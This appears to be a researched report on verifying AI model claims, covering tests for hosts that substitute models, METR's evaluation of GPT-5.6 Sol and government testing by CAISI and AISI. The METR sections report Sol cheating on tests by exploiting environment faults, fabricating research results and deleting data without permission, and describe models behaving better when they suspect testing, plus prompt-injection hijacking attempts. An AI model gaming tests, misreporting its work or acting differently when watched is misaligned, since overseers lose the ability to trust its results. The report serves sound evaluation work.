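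Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had complained of similar problems in 2025 and published a tool for finding them, *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The tool sends about 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the host's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's does, and measures the share of the copy's tool calls that are correctly formatted. In November 2025, formatting accuracy for Kimi K2 Thinking ranged from 100% at Fireworks to 83% at Chutes.

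Four hosts of an older Kimi model had formatting scores of 72% or 73%. Moonshot measured 73% and 76% for two standard open-source serving programs, one of them vLLM, so these hosts may have installed ordinary software without modifying it. Files that came with the model also caused some of the problems. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, which turn a conversation into the form a model expects.

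Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, and it used the results to promote its own service in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). However, hosts can check the results because Moonshot published its code and half of the test requests. A later version of the test, described in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, adds image reading, mathematics and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is practical for a host but difficult for a small customer.

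### Comparing two sets of answers

Benchmark scores can miss a change that affects the wording of answers more than their correctness. They also need questions with known answers, which a customer who uses a model to draft letters may not have. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a check that works with any prompts:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the customer's own work, and fix settings such as the maximum length of an answer.
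2. Send each prompt several times to a trusted copy of the model, such as the official weights running on the tester's own machine.
3. Send the same prompts the same number of times to the endpoint.
4. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ, and work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The measure of difference that Gao and colleagues found most effective is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In plain terms,

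MMD = (average similarity of two trusted answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a trusted answer and an endpoint answer).

Similarity here is the number of positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sets come from the same model, the three averages will be about equal and the MMD will be close to zero.

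Suppose the prompt asks for one word to complete "Tomorrow will be". Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "sunny" twice and "rainy" twice, and the endpoint answers "sunny" four times. Two of the six possible pairs of trusted answers match, so the first average is 1/3. All the endpoint's answers match one another, so the second average is 1. Eight of the 16 pairs of one trusted answer and one endpoint answer match, so the third average is 1/2. The MMD is 1/3 + 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 1/3.

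To see whether 1/3 is a large difference, the tester pools the eight answers and splits them at random into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible splits, 30 put both "rainy" answers in the same group, which again gives an MMD of 1/3. Chance would produce a difference this large 43% of the time, so the tester has no grounds for suspicion.

With ten answers from each source (five "sunny" and five "rainy" from the trusted copy, ten "sunny" from the endpoint), the MMD is 0.44. Only 3.3% of the possible divisions give a value that high. Before looking at the results, the tester has to set a false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest endpoints that the test will wrongly flag. The endpoint fails if that rate is 5% but passes if it is 1%.

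### What the test catches and misses

A test's power is the chance that it will detect a real change. Gao and colleagues measured power with 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They compared five open models with altered versions, some compressed and some watermarked (adjusted so that software can recognize their text). The median power was 77.4%. The test always detected a swap to a different model, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%.

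They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the official weights at both of two common levels of precision. Eleven endpoints failed. Fewer than one failure would be expected if all 31 had used the official weights.

All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. One of them differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the team did not share the work with any of the hosts before publication. The results are now out of date because the hosts have changed their models and software many times.

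Failing this test is evidence of a difference, but the difference may not matter to the customer. On programming tasks, where the team could check the answers, larger MMDs tended to accompany larger gaps in accuracy, but the correlation was only moderate (R² = 0.39).

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the test less effective in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. On smaller models with compressed weights, its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than flagging endpoints at random. They estimated chance differences by reshuffling the answers, as in the example above. Gao and colleagues had mostly drawn fresh answers from the trusted copy, and warn that reshuffling can reduce the test's power. This may explain part of the disagreement, but a buyer still can't be sure how much protection the test gives against compression.

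Cai and colleagues also tested what happens when a host sends only some requests to the substitute. With larger models, the test stopped working when the compressed version supplied only 20% of the answers, because the true MMD is proportional to the square of the substitute's share. At 20%, the MMD is 4% of what it would be under full replacement, so the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. At 0.8%, the share of requests that Claude's routing fault affected at first, the MMD is about 1/16,000 of its full size.

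Other checks that use only the text also have weaknesses. Asking a model for its name reveals at most the model's family, and a host can override the answer with a hidden instruction. A classifier trained to recognize models by their style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. Compression is also hard to detect with benchmarks. A compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so customers have good reason to write their own.

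Newer methods address some of these gaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a cheaper test, tried on 16 models, that can also estimate the share of requests a reseller diverts. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check reasoning effort without a reference copy. This would help in cases like Azure's, where the weights were right but the effort setting was wrong.

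### Closed models and proof of identity

All the tests that use a trusted copy of the model require its weights, which the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT do not release. Testers can still check resellers of these models by using the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

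Nobody outside can run the same comparison on the developer itself. A customer can save answers on the first day and compare later answers with them, which may reveal a change. But if the developer was already serving a weaker version than it advertised, the saved answers come from that version, and the customer won't detect the substitution by comparing them with later ones.

Vendors could strengthen the check, for example by giving each version a dated name and promising not to change it. Customers would then know which answers they can fairly compare, and could keep using a version they have tested. They would still have to trust the vendor to keep the promise, and it would not have prevented the faults in Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had not meant to change.

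Publishing the probabilities the model assigns to each word would help more, because even compressing the model shifts them. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that needs no special hardware. The probabilities also vary a little with hardware and software, so a small difference does not prove that the model has changed. Customers of closed models could track the probabilities over time, but could not check them against the official weights. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic and Amazon, did not offer the probabilities at all.

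The most secure option is a signed proof of which model is running. Some recent processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement identifying the software and weights inside it. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights while keeping them secret. A customer could then confirm that the model answering today is the one an outside laboratory tested. In a trial with a small Llama model, Cai and colleagues found that using the sealed area reduced total output by about 3% when 64 requests ran at once, and by 15% with a single request. Purely mathematical proofs, which need no trust in the chip maker, are much slower. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which proving one prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes.

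The main obstacle is that vendors have to agree to provide such proofs. A proof would also establish only which weights are in use. Anthropic's third fault in 2025 came from a bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code for its chips. A signed statement would have correctly identified the weights even though the system was giving wrong answers.

### Models open only to selected users

Some models are sold or used before most outsiders can test them. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in October 2026, so no one else could check a score for it by repeating the test. *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an invitation-only OpenAI program that gives security researchers more capable or more permissive models than the public gets. Both companies may have good reasons for caution, but restricting access also lets them choose who can check their claims.

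The model may also change before its general release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing its work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, their reviews describe a version that customers never received, as Meta's leaderboard rating for Llama 4 did, but here the error would make the vendor look worse. Readers could check this if each review gave an exact version identifier. Without one, a result from a limited release should count as provisional until someone repeats it on the public version.

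### How long a result stays valid

A test result for a downloaded model stays valid as long as the customer keeps the same weights, software and settings, but a result for a hosted product is valid only until the next change, which the customer may not hear about. For Claude Code, the longest period without a change was 22 days and the shortest was three. Artificial Analysis dates each endpoint result and repeats the tests periodically, which is a sensible minimum for anyone who publishes a comparison.

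Some findings stay true longer than others. If a model has solved a hard problem once, the same weights will still be able to solve it next year under the same conditions, but an error rate or a ranking of two products can be wrong within a week.

A customer who relies on an error rate therefore has to keep checking it, and how often is partly a statistical question. A monthly check has only about a 13% chance of falling within a four-day fault like the one caused by an instruction telling Claude Code to be brief. Daily checks would catch more faults, but with a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, a customer would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. To keep that chance to 5%, the customer would have to lower the rate to about 0.17% per check, and would then need more answers per day to detect the same change.

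## METR's inconclusive measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the model's general release. METR had the final version of the model and could read its written reasoning, which few outsiders can do. But it still could not establish how long a software task Sol can complete. The same test runs gave estimates of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

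### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the model completes half the time. It measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours, and usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

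1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a computer can mark automatically. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks.
2. METR connects the model to a harness and adjusts the setup on a small practice set of tasks. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance out of it.
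3. The model attempts each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all.
4. Software and people look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped, and assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. If *t* is the length of a task, *H* the time horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, then

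chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*).

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on 30-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on 8-hour tasks. The curve that passes through both points has *H* = 2 hours and *b* = 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, at two hours and 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, at eight hours. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which for this model would be 30 minutes. That shorter figure is more useful to a buyer who needs reliable work.

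A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also covers only self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and their length is the time they take someone new to the project. An employee who knows the company's code would often need less time than METR's contractors did.

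### Three scores for the same runs

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model through a programming interface, and to a version it calls "railfree", which presumably has fewer safeguards (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied the model's unedited written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access roughly matches the lowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

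METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about the expected answer that the test was meant to hide. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It did not publish the rate, and noted that the harness's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

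The example above shows why the treatment of these runs matters so much. Suppose the model cheated in 40% of its runs on 8-hour tasks, and the 20% success rate counts all of those runs as failures. The table shows the example's results under each scoring rule, alongside Sol's.

| Score for a run with cheating | Example: success on 8-hour tasks | Example: time horizon | Sol: time horizon | Sol: 95% interval |
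|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 20% | 2 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 33% | 3.2 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 60% | 25 hours | More than 270 hours | Not published |

In the last row of the example, the model succeeds on more than half of even the longest tasks. The curve therefore reaches 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends on how steeply it falls between 30 minutes and eight hours. A modest change in the scores can then move the horizon a long way.

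Each rule has a reasonable case behind it. Counting cheating as failure suits customers, who have no use for a program that only appears to work. METR also scored earlier models this way, so the results stay comparable. But scoring this way means assuming that a model that took a shortcut could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false.

Counting cheating as success suits an assessor who wants an upper limit on what the model can do. Finding a loophole takes some skill, and the run did achieve the goal the test checked. But exploiting a loophole may be far easier than doing the task, in which case the score reflects a flaw in the test.

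Dropping the dishonest runs treats them as missing data, on the grounds that a dishonest run reveals little about whether an honest one would have worked. This is fair if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot solve. But if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look more capable. For Sol, dropping them also left no data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

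If METR caught every case of cheating, Sol's horizon for honest work should lie between the first estimate and the last, but that range is too wide to be useful. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success under all three rules, so even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high. The two larger estimates also exceed 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

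METR could in principle have closed the loopholes and rerun the tests. But its evaluations normally take at least one or two weeks, and scores on the repaired tasks would not be strictly comparable with earlier models' scores unless METR retested those models too.

Sol also cheated outside METR's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes cases in which Sol cheated on tasks or fabricated research results while OpenAI staff were using it. OpenAI also had Sol continue earlier coding sessions in a simulation. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, about one session in 400 included an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That category is broader than cheating and includes deleting data without permission. OpenAI called the rate low but higher than GPT-5.5's,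 and advised users to supervise the model's coding work, especially on long tasks.

### The evidence behind METR's conclusion

METR still reached a conclusion about risk without a usable time horizon. It judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It also judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development, and did not reach "Critical", the highest level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

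METR can provide the trend as evidence without OpenAI's help, and the trend is more robust than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons of individual models were much less stable. If the human times were off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, a model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

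However, a trend only predicts what a new model will probably be like, so it could not have revealed whether Sol was an unusually large advance. Apart from METR's inconclusive runs, the evidence about Sol itself came from OpenAI. That evidence may still be sound, since Epoch's reruns of a science test matched developers' published scores to within a few points. OpenAI's judgment was also more reassuring than METR's, placing Sol below "High", the level under "Critical". But METR's conclusion is only partly an independent check on OpenAI's, because both depend on OpenAI's tests.

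### Too few long tasks

Cheating worsened a second problem, which is that few of the 228 tasks in METR's test set for Sol are hard enough for the strongest models. None takes a person more than 30 hours. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February it described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

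Thirty-one tasks are too few for a precise estimate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model passes half of them. Repeated runs on one task often give the same result, so it is safer to count each task once. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/31), or about 18 percentage points. If *b* = 1, as in the earlier example, a success rate of 32% instead of 50% would roughly halve the horizon, and 68% would roughly double it. METR gives a similar figure in a March 2026 note on its assumptions, saying that the limited choice of tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

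The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten a logistic curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. METR found that other reasonable curves would reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

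The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these times are more often guesses than measurements. Cotra does not take METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. That estimate had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than Sol's under METR's usual scoring rule, so Sol's result would have been imprecise even without the dispute over cheating.

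In June 2026, METR also could not establish an upper limit on the abilities of another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR had tried to find one quickly by giving the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. However, Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic, and said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

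METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the report adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled about every four months. At that rate, the best models would go from a 12-hour horizon to a 96-hour one in a year. METR would then need tasks that take a person more than two working weeks, and having several people complete each one would be slow and expensive.

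Some of the new tasks have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, Newsroom America reported, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said that much more work was needed. These tasks have no automatic marker for a model to exploit, which should rule out some of the cheating seen with Sol. But people have to judge the results, so an evaluator can run fewer tasks, and a model may still mislead the judges.

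### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability could spoil a capability test by deliberately doing badly. Sol's cheating looks more like an attempt to score well, so there is no particular reason to think it was holding back on METR's tasks. Evaluation awareness is a larger worry in tests of conduct, where a model might behave well only because it suspects that someone is watching.

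The best evidence that this happens comes from experiments that change a model's reasoning and measure the effect. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one that Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions (roughly, secret rule-breaking) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment shows that o3's suspicion of being tested affected its behavior, and that an ordinary test could have made the model look considerably safer than it was.

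The evidence on how much Sol reasons about being tested or graded is mixed. According to Transformer, Apollo found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. But Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's broader measure of "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. METR also noticed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment. These findings can all be true, because a model can reason about how to satisfy a grader without mentioning that it is in a test. Apollo's result is also ambiguous, because Sol may have suspected a test less often or may have suspected one without writing it down.

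Written reasoning helps with the first possibility but not much with the second. OpenAI checked whether Sol could control what appears in its reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. Sol managed this 1.3% of the time when its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The low figure suggests that Sol would have trouble deliberately keeping its thoughts out of its written reasoning, but it could still have a suspicion that it never puts into words.

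Detecting a model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested requires access to its internal activity. Apollo Research cites work in which Anthropic looked for internal signs of this suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, while the internal signs appeared without any mention in 6.5%. Anthropic also suppressed these signs in two models and saw some kinds of misconduct increase. Methods for reading a model's internal activity are still imperfect, so the 6.5% figure is an estimate and may include false alarms. Anthropic did this work on its own models, and an outside evaluator with ordinary access could not have repeated it.

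Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own testers, including to the model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, and a way to suppress evaluation awareness. Apollo provides this kind of testing, so it would benefit from such a rule, but its argument is supported by the o3 experiment, in which editing the reasoning was essential to the result.

More access would have helped METR less with measuring Sol's time horizon. METR already had Sol's written reasoning, which can expose a shortcut that looks like honest work in the final answer. Sol's internal activity might reveal a few more shortcuts, but neither source can show whether Sol would have solved a task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. METR needed more long tasks with fewer loopholes to find that out.

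METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It acknowledged that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether such a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehavior, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

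### The terms of the evaluation

METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR said the two sides had informally agreed that the reviewers would check only for confidential material and intellectual property. It also said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had become public.

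The formal terms gave OpenAI more power than that, because it would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's conclusion about self-improvement relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the right could have covered that conclusion if the scores were not public. There is no sign that OpenAI used the right, and the published post does not flatter its product. But readers see only published evaluations, so they might never know if a company blocked an unfavorable conclusion, much as they cannot tell why a legal AI product is missing from Vals's reports.

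METR warned that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It defended the arrangement as a useful way to develop outside testing, and considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for trade secrets. Trade secrets are a fair reason for a company to review a report, but they do not explain why it should also be able to block a conclusion about risk, which METR could state without the confidential details.

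The terms vary between companies and evaluations. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the text as well as review it, although METR approved the final version. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. For a broader view, it referred readers to a later assessment that used much more of Anthropic's internal information.

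## Government testing institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only because OpenAI let it, and OpenAI could have blocked parts of the result. The two best-known government testers, in Washington and London, also rely on companies' consent to test closed models, even though governments can pass laws and keep secrets. They can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without permission.

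### Two institutes without powers of their own

The US Commerce Department set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it did all the work described here as CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory.

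Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the government's science and technology ministry, also dates from 2023. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which would be roughly $80 million. The American center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

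No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the center the authority to do its job.

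For now, CAISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that such agreements let the government test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which few other outsiders get. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company can ignore CAISI's advice.

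### CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 but cites a market value from July 17, so it probably appeared about a month after the model did.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. To check for mistakes in the setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, and on a mathematics exam.

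For most tasks with many steps, CAISI connected each model to the same simple harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The harness comes from Inspect, a free testing program that AISI built. CAISI limited how much text each model could process per task, counting it in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique tokens, with rereading bringing its total input to 10 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000, just under CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

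Models given equal token budgets can still cost very different amounts to run, because developers charge different prices per token. CAISI published no price comparison for GLM-5.2, so buyers can't tell from the evaluation whether the model is good value. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models did cover cost, and the Chinese models also did worse on that measure, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

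The table shows seven of the nine tests. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine) | Yes | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | No | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
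| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | Yes | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark CAISI wrote. The 19-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 points.

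The contrast between results on SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench is weak evidence that Z.ai trained its model on the public tests, because the two tests evidently measure different skills. American models also rank differently on them, with GPT-5.5 trailing Opus 4.8 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but leading it by 17 on PortBench. Keeping PortBench private keeps it out of training data but also prevents outsiders from investigating further.

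CAISI also combined its results into one number per model. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI's charts use the same scale as Chatbot Arena's ratings, but compare models with questions instead of with each other. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, then four months old.

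These lags depend on the choice of tests. Every model in the table scores at least 97% on the school mathematics exam, so that exam hardly separates them. The software and hacking tasks probably account for most of the gap. A company that wants help with chemistry questions would lose much less by choosing GLM-5.2 than "six months behind" suggests.

The safety results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through a planted email, calendar entry or document. Anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

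### What downloadable weights leave unsolved

Z.ai could not refuse CAISI access, set a deadline, review the report or change the weights CAISI had downloaded. Another laboratory can rerun the public tests on the same weights to check CAISI's scores.

Getting these results may take some effort. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores fell by 5–10%. CAISI warns that testing the model through Z.ai's own service could also give different results, especially on safety, because a host can add its own filters. Contamination is also almost as hard to rule out as it is for a closed model.

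CAISI's next published test, conducted with AISI, shows how much access to a model's weights helps these institutes. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes reported their results on July 23, before that date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of hacking tests. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is therefore based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

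Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same comparison, although CAISI's earlier report had given it 21.4%, perhaps because of a difference in setup. The best American models averaged 76.2%, but Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name them. The institutes had also tested the American models with filters off. Readers can check only the Chinese models' scores for themselves.

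The other main test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The gap soon narrowed. In December 2026 AISI reported that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 on two new simulated networks. In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) reports that Kimi completed the easier one in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is no real difference. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. AISI gave no figure for Mythos 5, so the models' costs can't be compared. As in The Last Ones, nobody was defending the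 networks.

### Whether CAISI is a neutral judge

The American government wants American AI companies to win customers, and President Trump's AI Action Plan also requires CAISI to evaluate their foreign competitors' systems. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised CAISI's research for deepening the country's "AI competitive ecosystem". CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, and include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The American models were tested with their filters off, so a paying customer might get less help with hacking tasks than the charts suggest.

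CAISI's measurements show little sign of bias. CAISI used the prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, confirmed two of Z.ai's own results, and called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. AISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched the best models from four months earlier, the same lag that CAISI found. The two institutes work together, so AISI's result is not a fully independent check, but it would probably have exposed a large distortion.

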